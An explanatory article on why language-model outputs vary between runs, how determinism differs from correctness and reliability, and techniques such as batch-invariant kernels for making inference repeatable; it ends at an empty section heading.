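# Determinism, output constraints and the correctness of language-model answers

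## What repeatable, correct and reliable mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It produces an answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. This is awkward for anyone who builds software on a model or has to act on its answers.

People who want more dependable answers from a language model have four main options. They can fix the randomness, so that the same prompt (the text a user sends to the model) produces the same output. They can constrain the output by blocking any text that would break a required form or fall outside a list of allowed answers. They can check each answer with a test, a person or a second model before accepting it. Or they can try again, by asking several times and comparing the results, or by sending a mistake back for correction. These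 measures affect different properties of an answer, and it is easy to achieve one property while believing you have achieved another. For example, a model with fixed randomness and constrained output can still return the same wrong answer, in valid form, every time.

### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, which are chunks of text: whole words, parts of words, sometimes single characters. For the Claude models a token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model takes all the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

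$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes around 500 rounds.

Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that after "The sky is" a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "blue", 0.3 to "clear" and 0.1 to "grey" at temperature 1. The same logits give 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but never their order. So if "grey" is the true continuation, lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to produce it.

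Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats temperature zero as a special case, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token:

$$y_t = \arg\max_w \; p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. This is a rule about tokens, and the text it produces need not be the most probable text. Say a model opens with "Yes" at 0.6 and "No" at 0.4. After "Yes" it splits evenly between two ways of going on, so each complete text has probability 0.3. After "No" there is only one way to go on, and that text has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and ends up with one of the less probable texts.

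Two other common settings remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only A and B. At temperature 1, rescaling then raises their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

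The randomness comes from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence, so in principle a fixed seed makes even high-temperature sampling repeat exactly, as long as the probabilities are also the same each time.

In practice, vendors promise less than that. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes outputs as "mostly deterministic", Google Cloud offers a "best effort", and Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Users can't always set the temperature, either. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. The entry for Claude Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warns that requests that set temperature,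 top-p or top-k can return an error.

### Determinism and correctness

A function $f$ is deterministic if the same input always gives exactly the same output, that is, if $f(x) = f(x')$ whenever $x = x'$. Anyone can look for a violation by running the same input twice and comparing the outputs, even if they know nothing about the task.

An output $y$ is correct for task $x$ if it belongs to $S(x)$, the set of outputs that meet the task's specification. Testing this requires a specification and only one run. A program that prints "42" for every question is deterministic, but its output is correct only for questions whose answer is 42.

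The set $S(x)$ often has many members. For this reason, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, graded programs by running tests on them. The older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution fails because so many differently written programs do the same job.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built customer-service tasks along the same lines in *τ-bench*. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle, and the conversation can take any course. The agent (a model that can use tools, here a shop's order system) succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and its replies include the amounts of money the customer needed to know. They acknowledge that this test can pass a bad run, such as one where the agent issues the return without asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy forbids.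 A test is therefore a substitute for the specification and may be less strict.

All four combinations of repeatable and correct occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) provides the example of an answer that is neither. When asked the same question three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave the dates 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, and the prompt had asked for a date only if the model knew it. The other three examples are illustrations.

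| | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | The capital of France: "Paris" on every run | The number of days in February 2100: "29" on every run (2100 is not a leap year) |
| Not repeatable | A note declining an invitation: new wording on every run, and any of the notes would do | One date, three attempts: three different wrong dates |

Making output repeatable moves an answer up a row in this table, but repeatability as defined does not move it from the right-hand column to the left. For a task like the note, where thousands of texts would be fine, insisting on one of them does not make the answer any more correct.

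### Three levels of repeatability

"The same output" can mean several things. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels, and the distinction is useful whether or not one accepts the paper's wider argument.

The strictest level is identical text, character for character. Checking it is trivial, since a program only has to compare two strings.

A looser level of repeatability requires only that the distribution of outputs stay the same. For example, a model might answer a sum with 12 on 70% of runs and 14 on the other 30%, both this month and next. Any two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the distribution has not changed. Checking this takes many runs. With 100, the measured share of 12s will typically miss the true 70% by four or five percentage points, so a small drift would go unnoticed.

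At the third level, two outputs have the same meaning or the same final answer. "The total is 12" and "That makes 12 eggs" give the same answer in different words. Checking this requires extracting the answer or judging whether two texts mean the same thing, and that judgment can be wrong.

Identical text guarantees an identical final answer, but not the other way round. A stable distribution guarantees neither, as the 70/30 model shows. Which level matters depends on how the output is used. A program that extracts one number from a reply is unaffected by the wording around it, but a test suite that compares logs line by line fails if a comma changes. A model can meet all three levels and still be wrong, because none of them requires the output to meet the specification.

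### Success over several attempts

When a model's output depends on chance, its correctness on a given prompt is measured by the share $p$ of runs that succeed, called pass@1. The accuracy that benchmarks report is usually pass@1 averaged over many tasks.

Two further measures cover repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct; Chen and colleagues used it for code. The second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that all k attempts are correct, and Yao and colleagues proposed it for work like customer service, where every customer needs the right outcome. If attempts are independent, both follow from $p$:

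$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

If a model has a success rate of 0.9 on a task, its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999. Its pass^4, the chance that all four succeed, is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The model looks nearly perfect on the first measure, yet it fails at least once in about a third of all sets of four attempts. Over ten attempts, pass^10 falls to 0.349. To succeed on all ten attempts nine times out of ten, a model would need a single-try success rate of about 0.9895.

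The 0.9999 applies only if someone can identify a correct answer among the samples. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of the k samples. A programmer with a good test suite has something close to that oracle. If a person gets four answers to a legal question, cannot tell which are right and chooses one at random, the probability that it is correct is still 0.9.

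*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also lists independence between attempts among the explicit assumptions behind both measures. When attempts tend to repeat each other's mistakes, pass@k and pass^k move closer together. In the extreme case, all four attempts succeed or fail together, and both measures equal 0.9.

Two models with the same average success rate over a set of tasks can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose model A solves each of ten tasks with probability 0.9, while model B always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Both have an average pass@1 of 0.9.

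| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.656 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A fully deterministic model always behaves like B, because on any one prompt it either succeeds every time or fails every time. B has the better pass^4, but on average it gives no more right answers than A. With retries and a way to recognize success, A will almost certainly complete all ten tasks, while B will never complete the tenth.

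Nobody observes $p$ directly. Testers run a task $n$ times, count $c$ successes, and estimate the two measures for that task by counting subsets of the runs:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 210 ways to choose four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.6. Every choice of four includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1. Putting 9/10 straight into the earlier formulas would instead give 0.656 for pass^4. On average, this method overestimates pass^k and underestimates pass@k, and the bias is largest when there are few runs.

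### Reliability

A reliable model is correct on every run and when the task is reworded without changing its meaning, so that "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" lead to the same correct action. Repeatability under one exact prompt is only part of this, because users word the same request differently.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use "reliable" in nearly this sense, for a model that consistently produces correct outputs. They group prompts into families of four close variants and multiply the four pass^k values. Some variants change the right answer as well as the wording, so the test covers slightly more than rewording. A model with a success rate of 0.9 on each of the four prompts has a probability of 0.656 of getting all four right on a single pass, and of 0.9¹⁶, or 0.185, of getting each of them right four times out of four.

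*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as independent of accuracy. It follows fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers want equipment that behaves the same way each time and fails in ways they can foresee. One of its twelve metrics, outcome consistency, gives each task a score of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that task, and averages the scores over tasks. A success rate of 1 or 0 scores 1, a rate of 0.9 or 0.1 scores 0.64, and a rate of 0.5 scores 0. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets the maximum score.

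An operator can plan around a task that a model always fails by giving it to a person, but it is harder to plan around a task that the model fails unpredictably. The operator still has to check the model's outputs against a specification to learn that it always fails, because a high consistency score doesn't show whether the outputs are correct.

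## The argument that determinism is overrated, and the replies

Programmers often blame randomness when a language model writes bad code, usually in arguments that compare models to compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's source code into machine code a processor can run. Enthusiasts say people will soon stop reading a model's output before using it, just as hardly anyone reads a compiler's. Sceptics reply that compilers are deterministic and models are not.

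In the essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, the programmer Isaac Vando agrees with the sceptics that models are not like compilers, but thinks they give the wrong reason.

### A compiler that makes random choices

A compiler makes many decisions that don't matter to the programmer, such as which register (a small storage slot inside the processor) holds which value. Vando imagines a compiler that picks registers at random. Compiling the same program twice would almost certainly produce two different files of machine code, so it isn't deterministic. But both files would do what the program describes, and the compiler would be as useful as a deterministic one.

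Vando then makes a language model deterministic with a short script. The script prompts a small Llama model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot, first at temperature 0, then at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, and then at 0.7 with no seed. On a second run, the first two stories were identical to the originals and the third was different. A programmer using this deterministic model to write code would still run into all the usual problems.

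So determinism is neither necessary for trusting a compiler nor enough for trusting a model. Vando concludes that the trust comes from semantics, because "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." Semantics here means a definition of what every program in the language does, which for Java runs to 892 pages. If a Java program behaves differently from the definition, the compiler or another tool has a bug that someone can fix. Prompts have no such definition, so if a model's code isn't what the user wanted, there is no bug in the tool to fix, and the user can only learn what the code does by inspecting or testing it.

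The definition of a programming language determines which machine code is correct for a program $x$. This set of correct outputs, $S(x)$, is large, and a compiler may return any member of it. When $x$ is a prompt such as "make the login page more secure", nobody has written down which outputs belong to $S(x)$.

Could prompts have exact semantics? Vando considers this and sees two problems. The prompt would start to look like a programming language, so people would be back to writing code by hand. And some external tool would still have to check that the model's output matched the prompt. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a system built along these lines. A programmer writes a specification, a language model writes the code, and a verifier checks the code against the specification. The specification counts as unambiguous if it allows only one output for each input:

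$$\forall x, o_1, o_2:\; pre(x) \land q(x,o_1) \land q(x,o_2) \Rightarrow o_1 = o_2$$

Here $pre(x)$ means that $x$ is a permitted input, and $q(x,o)$ means that the specification accepts $o$ as the output for $x$. Two runs of the model can produce quite different code, but any code that meets the specification computes the same function. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, finds that researchers more often use a deterministic program to check a model's translation afterwards than constrain the model while it writes.

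### Programs that vary and are provably correct

The idea that a program can behave differently on each run and still be correct is much older than language models. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, based a way of writing programs on it. A guarded command is an instruction that may run only if a condition, called the guard, is true. If several guards are true at once, the machine may pick any of those commands.

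One of Dijkstra's examples finds the place of the largest value in a list. Say the values are 3, 7, 7 and 5, at places 0 to 3. The program starts with $k = 0$ and works through the other places $j$ in order, with two commands to choose from:

- if $f(j) \le f(k)$, leave $k$ as it is;
- if $f(j) \ge f(k)$, set $k$ to $j$.

At place 1, only the second guard is true, since 7 is larger than 3, and $k$ becomes 1. At place 2, the values are equal, so both guards are true and the machine may keep $k$ at 1 or change it to 2. At place 3, $k$ stays the same. The program ends with 1 on some runs and 2 on others, and both answers are correct.

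The proof has to cover both choices. Throughout the run, $f(k)$ is the largest value the program has checked so far. Leaving $k$ alone keeps this true when the new value is no larger than $f(k)$, and switching $k$ to the new place keeps it true when the new value is no smaller. Once the program has checked every place, $f(k)$ is the largest value in the list. When there is a tie, the proof holds whichever command the machine picks.

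Dijkstra's general rule uses the weakest precondition, $wp(S,R)$: the condition that must hold at the start for program $S$ to be guaranteed to finish with result $R$. For a choice between commands $S_1,\dots,S_n$ with guards $B_1,\dots,B_n$, the rule is

$$wp(\text{IF},R) = (B_1 \lor \dots \lor B_n) \land \forall i\,(B_i \Rightarrow wp(S_i,R))$$

At least one guard must be true, and every command that could run must lead to $R$. A program that meets this strict standard has a success rate of exactly 1, even though its output varies.

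However, the guarantee covers only what $R$ states. The program above is guaranteed to finish with $k = 1$ or $k = 2$, but neither value in particular is guaranteed. Another program that relies on getting the first of the two places will sometimes fail. *Djinnlang*'s condition would reject "find a place of the largest value" as ambiguous, but accept "find the first such place".

### Randomness that makes errors rarer

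Some algorithms make random choices on purpose. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, can choose at random how to split a list. Beame explains in *Randomized Algorithms* that such choices make the algorithm fast and simple but don't affect whether the result is right. Other algorithms have a small chance of error, which repeated runs reduce.

The best-known example tests whether a large number $n$ is prime. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, built on a condition that Gary Miller had introduced, and the test is now known as Miller-Rabin. It picks a random number $b$ smaller than $n$, called a base, and looks at the remainders that certain powers of $b$ leave on division by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainders fit a known pattern. If they break the pattern, $n$ is certainly composite (not prime). Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three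 quarters of the possible bases break the pattern. The chance that $k$ independent random bases all miss is therefore below

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k$$

With 30 bases, the chance of error is less than one in a billion billion. With 50, it is below $2^{-100}$, and Beame notes that a hardware fault is more likely than such an error.

The bound depends on choosing new bases at random. Base 2 does not reveal that 2047 = 23 × 89 is composite, because $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 2047, and the later powers then fit the pattern for a prime. A test that always used base 2 would be deterministic and would wrongly identify 2047 as prime every time. Only about 12% of bases fail for 2047, so ten random ones would all fail about once in two billion tries.

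Adding more fixed bases makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them. *Primality Testing Revisited* cites a 29-digit composite number that passes as "probably prime" for every base in a particular set. Rabin points out that with random bases, the test may be wrong about a number on one run and right on others, so it isn't consistently wrong about any number.

The comparison with language models holds for the fixed computation, since running greedy decoding again under identical conditions, like trying base 2 again, adds no evidence. The comparison is much weaker for random sampling. Rabin's bound is proved for every number, and the draws are independent by design. Nobody has proved such a bound for a language model's answers. If a model gives the same wrong date on 90% of its samples, more samples will mostly repeat the mistake.

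### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Vivek Haldar, who had described language models as compilers, defends the comparison in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* Haldar meant that natural language is another step up in abstraction, as high-level languages were after assembly code, which doesn't require models to share every property of compilers. Haldar also argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that they can do the same with models by writing detailed specifications, testing outputs and feeding the results back.

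Haldar lists parts of ordinary computing that already behave unpredictably. Garbage collection, which frees unused memory, starts at irregular moments. Threads, which are tasks running side by side, take turns in an unpredictable order. A cache, which stores recently used data, may or may not hold the data a program needs.

These examples support Vando's argument better than Haldar's. A garbage collector may run at any time, but it must not free memory that the program still needs. A cache miss makes a program slower and leaves the data unchanged. In each case the specification allows the timing to vary but requires the result to be right. A language model that invents a function that doesn't exist has produced a wrong result, which is a different kind of unreliability from variable timing.

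Engineers can deal with that sort too, if they can detect it. A computer receiving a file over a bad connection can compare checksums, short codes calculated from the contents, and ask for the file again if they don't match. Haldar's equivalent for programming is to run the code and compare its behaviour with what the user intended. How well this works depends on the tests. Where no good test exists, as with much legal or strategic advice, both the parts and the system remain unreliable.

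### The case that compilers earn trust through determinism

The security company Trail of Bits makes the opposing case in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025). It argues that comparing language models to compilers overlooks the fundamental distinction between them, which is determinism. But it attributes two properties to compilers, determinism and semantic preservation, which means that the machine code does what the source code specifies. It also accepts that a compiler may choose registers or rearrange a loop as long as the program's behaviour stays the same, a condition that Vando's random compiler meets.

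The company's own test helps to show which property matters. It asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a small C function into Python. The function takes a whole number and returns that number plus one. All three models gave the same translation, `return n + 1`, and none accounted for the fact that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. On most machines, the largest value of C's standard integer type is 2,147,483,647. Adding one to it in C is "undefined behaviour", so the result might wrap round to a negative number, or the program might crash or do anything else. Python returns 2,147,483,648.

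Randomness can't explain the omission, since three separate models produced identical code. Fixing the seed would have reproduced the same translation. If the translation is faulty, the fault is that it doesn't preserve the original's meaning.

Even that is debatable, because the Python function returns the same result as the C code for every input on which C defines a result. The translation is wrong only if the original developer relied on what a particular compiler does at the limit, and the C code doesn't show whether they did. Trail of Bits acknowledges that an exact translation is impossible without knowing what the developer intended. The models could have helped by flagging the question, but the problem is the missing specification, as Vando argued.

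The company's other example supports the same argument. Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, crashed on a developer's Mac. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but the tool now returned nothing and its tests failed. The cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the Mac could not tell apart. Claude didn't know the relevant facts about the program and the system it ran on, and making Claude's output repeatable would not have supplied them.

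A stronger argument for determinism is that real specifications are incomplete, and people come to rely on details that the specifications leave out. A deterministic tool keeps those details the same. Trail of Bits gives the example of asking a model to make a function handle errors. One run might produce code that catches exceptions, another might check the inputs first, and others might return an error code or log the problem. Any of these might be fine alone. But if a team regenerates the function each week and the rest of its program relies on error codes, a version without them will break something.

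This applies to compilers as well. Encryption code often has to take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker may be able to work out the key from differences in timing. As Trail of Bits explains, most programming languages give developers no way to require this. A compiler that makes random choices could produce a safe version in one run and a leaky one in the next, and both would be correct by the language definition. A deterministic compiler produces the same machine code from the same source each time, so a developer can inspect it once and rely on getting it again. So Vando goes too far in calling determinism "completely irrelevant".

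### Testing, debugging and aviation

Determinism also makes tests more informative. If a deterministic program passes a test on some input, it will pass again on that input as long as the software and hardware stay the same. If a program's output varies at random, one pass shows only that it can succeed. Even 300 passes in a row don't rule out occasional failures, since a program that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

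Debugging has the same problem. If an error appears once in a thousand runs, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and a similar number to check that a repair worked. Dijkstra had worked mostly on machines with little ability to detect their own faults, so a program that behaved differently on a second run was strong evidence of broken hardware. He wrote that he had to overcome "considerable mental resistance" before taking nondeterministic programs seriously.

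These arguments carry the most weight in safety-critical engineering, and people often cite aviation. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to get software approved. In *AC 20-115D*, the FAA tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level, which depends on how serious a failure would be. One objective is that source code conforms to the coding standard, and another is that test procedures are correct. According to Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), a main principle of DO-178C is to require several layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses.

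The previous version, DO-178B, explicitly required determinism of tools used to write or check the software. Engineers could rely on a tool without verifying its output only if the tool was qualified, and only deterministic tools could be qualified. But in *Order 8110.49* (2003), the FAA told its staff that requiring identical output for identical input was often "too restrictive". A tool counted as deterministic if someone could establish that every possible variation in its output was correct.

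The FAA gave the example of a diagram-drawing tool whose output depended partly on the sequence of entries in an internal table. The user couldn't control the sequence but could show that the output was correct. Tools that affected the final program loaded onto the aircraft still had to give exactly the same output each time. The agency didn't explain this exception. A likely reason is that engineers test and approve one particular file, and the same FAA order allowed a manufacturer to prove that a copy matched approved software by comparing the two bit by bit.

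A later FAA research report found that the industry was confused about the requirement. Companies said they didn't know how to demonstrate determinism, and most applicants didn't raise the subject. The researchers rejected the 2003 reading for their own work and kept to the strict rule of one output per input, though they suggested that "predictability" might be a better term for future guidelines. They also noted that compilers were not qualified. Because a compiler's determinism wasn't enough to give engineers confidence in the compiled program, they kept the code simple, tested it thoroughly and used the same compiler settings throughout.

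The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) removed the 2003 passage, and DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, now covers tools. It requires written requirements for each tool, and checks that the tool meets them and that they suit the job. For multicore processors, the FAA's *AC 20-193* (2024) defines determinism as "the ability to produce a predictable outcome", within a specific time and repeatably. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such processors, says the agency uses this definition because nobody can demonstrate the stricter kind of determinism on them.

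Determinism alone wouldn't get a neural network certified for aviation use. The Air Current, an aviation news site, points out that a "frozen" network, one that no longer learns, can be deterministic, and early certification work concentrates on such networks. Engineers still have to work out how to trace a network's behaviour back to written requirements.

Software teams can similarly use variable tools to make a fixed final product. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes an approach in which a language model writes data-analysis code, people can read and correct it, and the validated program then runs without the model. Any remaining error is an ordinary bug that recurs until someone notices it, but one fix removes it permanently. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) proposes a looser arrangement. A model may work differently on each run inside an isolated area, but its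 results must pass checks before they have any official effect. The paper recommends giving models tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce.

### Determinism and predictability

A process is predictable if someone can tell in advance, at least roughly, what it will do. Determinism doesn't guarantee this. SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit code, always gives the same code for the same text. But changing one letter changes about half the bits, in a way that nobody can foresee without running the function. Dijkstra's program is not deterministic, but it is predictable in this rough sense. We can't tell whether it will return place 1 or place 2, but we know that the value there will be 7.

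A model with greedy decoding is deterministic in principle, but this doesn't guarantee similar answers to prompts that differ by even one word. Suppose someone asks whether a contract is valid, and the model assigns a probability of 0.51 to "Yes" and 0.49 to "No". If replacing "contract" with "agreement" swaps these probabilities, greedy decoding switches from "Yes" on every run to "No" on every run. With sampling at temperature 1, the share of "Yes" answers falls from 51% to 49%, which hardly anyone would notice.

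Greedy decoding is more repeatable here, but it is also more sensitive to the wording. It gives the user less warning that neither answer is strongly favored, because ten greedy runs would all agree, while ten samples would almost certainly include both answers.

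## How a model's output is made repeatable, and what that costs

The ten greedy runs in that example agree only if the model computes the same logits every time. On a shared server it often doesn't, so the same prompt can get different answers even at temperature zero.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of that AI company, gives an extreme example:

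$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, 0.1 is too small to change $10^{20}$, so rounding removes it. On the right, the two huge numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

A model computes each logit by adding up long lists of numbers on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The GPU programs that run a language model, known as kernels, don't add results in whatever order the processors finish. If they did, the total would vary, which is why people often blame parallelism for inconsistent output. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

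The order depends on how many other people are using the server. To keep a GPU busy, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and kernels divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers for each request on two processors. With one request, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the kernel then combines the two partial sums. With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers from left to right.

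Say the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds them from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and the same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000. If it adds them in pairs, the partial sums are 1000 and 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010. The server would give the same total again for the same batch, but a user controls only one request in the batch.

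Real differences are much smaller, and most have no effect. Greedy decoding picks another token only if the error closes the gap between the top two logits. An error of 0.01 can swap logits of 14.203 and 14.201, but not 14.2 and 11.9. Zhu, Thai and colleagues traced most of the error to the points where results pass from one kernel to the next (*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, 2026). Kernels mostly calculate with 32 bits per number but usually round their results to 16 bits.

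One changed token can change the rest of an answer, because the model then continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and hardly any matched immediately after it. Longer answers are more likely to change. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of changing, a 100-token answer would be unchanged 90% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time.

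### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the answers gave his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference did not affect correctness.

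The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. The attention step, for example, combines information from all earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 of them, a standard kernel might divide them into four pieces of 250 because that suits the number of free processors. The batch-invariant kernel always cuts pieces of 256, which leaves a last piece of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

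The fixed order slows generation because the kernel can no longer adapt to the load. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard time.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) had a model judge whether documents met a regulatory requirement, with eight streams of requests running at once. With ordinary kernels, the text varied for 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict for five. With batch-invariant kernels, none of the 350 outputs varied, and the job took 18% longer. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, processed 24% to 36% fewer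 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on much larger models.

### Decode, verify and roll back

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs repeatable output. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode cut throughput to about 415 tokens per second.

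LLM-42 avoids this by generating text with the fast kernels and checking it afterwards:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other users' prompts, so the first token is always the same.
2. It generates the next few tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is running.
3. The same model recomputes those tokens in a single pass of fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of the additions, and this pass gives the same result on every run.
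4. If all the tokens match, the server keeps them, along with one extra token from the checking pass. If one doesn't match, the server keeps the tokens before it, substitutes the checker's token and discards everything after that.

Suppose the fast kernels continue "born" with "in New York", but the checking pass gives "Queens" after "born in". The server keeps "in", replaces "New York" with "Queens", and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results it had stored for these tokens with the checker's, because those numbers can differ slightly even when the tokens match.

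Checking takes little compute because one pass covers many tokens, while generation needs a pass for each. Checking more tokens at a time makes each check more efficient, but the server has to recompute more tokens after a mistake. It recomputed about 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. Across eight workloads in which every request had to be deterministic, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below the ordinary speed.

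### Fixed batch sizes, proofs and different chips

CoRun keeps the standard kernels and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then always pads the batch to the maximum number of rows with dummy entries. In the four-number example, the batch would always contain four rows, and the additions would always run from left to right.

The method relies on a property that most standard kernels already have, called position invariance. If $F_n$ is a kernel working on a batch $X$ of $n$ requests, and $P$ reorders the batch, then

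$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

A request gets the same result in any position, as long as $n$ stays the same. Zhao and colleagues disabled or replaced the few operations that lack this property. Generating one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

Besides varying the batch size, a server may process long prompts in pieces and reuse stored work from earlier requests. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic only if none of this affects the logits. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random number generator must get bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both runs reach.

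They then tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every type. In the 90 cases where the prompt was processed in different-sized pieces, vLLM's logits never matched, with either of the two attention kernels tested. Different logits don't necessarily produce different text, but these modes guarantee less than their names suggest. Vosti, which comes with machine-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang or vLLM in default mode.

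All these guarantees assume one type of chip. When Suzuki moved a deterministic system to a different GPU model, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical prompts. Using 32-bit numbers throughout makes such flips rare, but Zhu and colleagues found that this slows generation by a factor of 4.2 to 13.1. Their method, HEAL, recovers much of the lost precision by splitting certain numbers into a 16-bit value and a 16-bit remainder. It adds 70% to 120% to the time per token. HEAL doesn't guarantee identical text, but it was as repeatable as full 32-bit arithmetic on their test tasks.

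### Storing the answer

The simplest way to repeat an answer is to save it. A response cache stores each answer under its exact prompt, model name and settings, and returns the stored text when the same request comes in again. This uses some storage but avoids running the model a second time. The cache doesn't help if the prompt differs by even one character, and a wrong answer stays in it until someone removes it.

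Prompt caching, which many providers offer, stores the server's intermediate work on a prompt for reuse, but the model still generates a new answer each time. It can make output less repeatable. Suzuki compared pairs of same-day runs of Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's Gemini API. When neither run used cached work, the texts differed in 0.2% of pairs. When exactly one did, they differed in 99.8%, although the verdict never changed. Caching had no such effect on OpenAI's models.

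### How repeatable hosted services are

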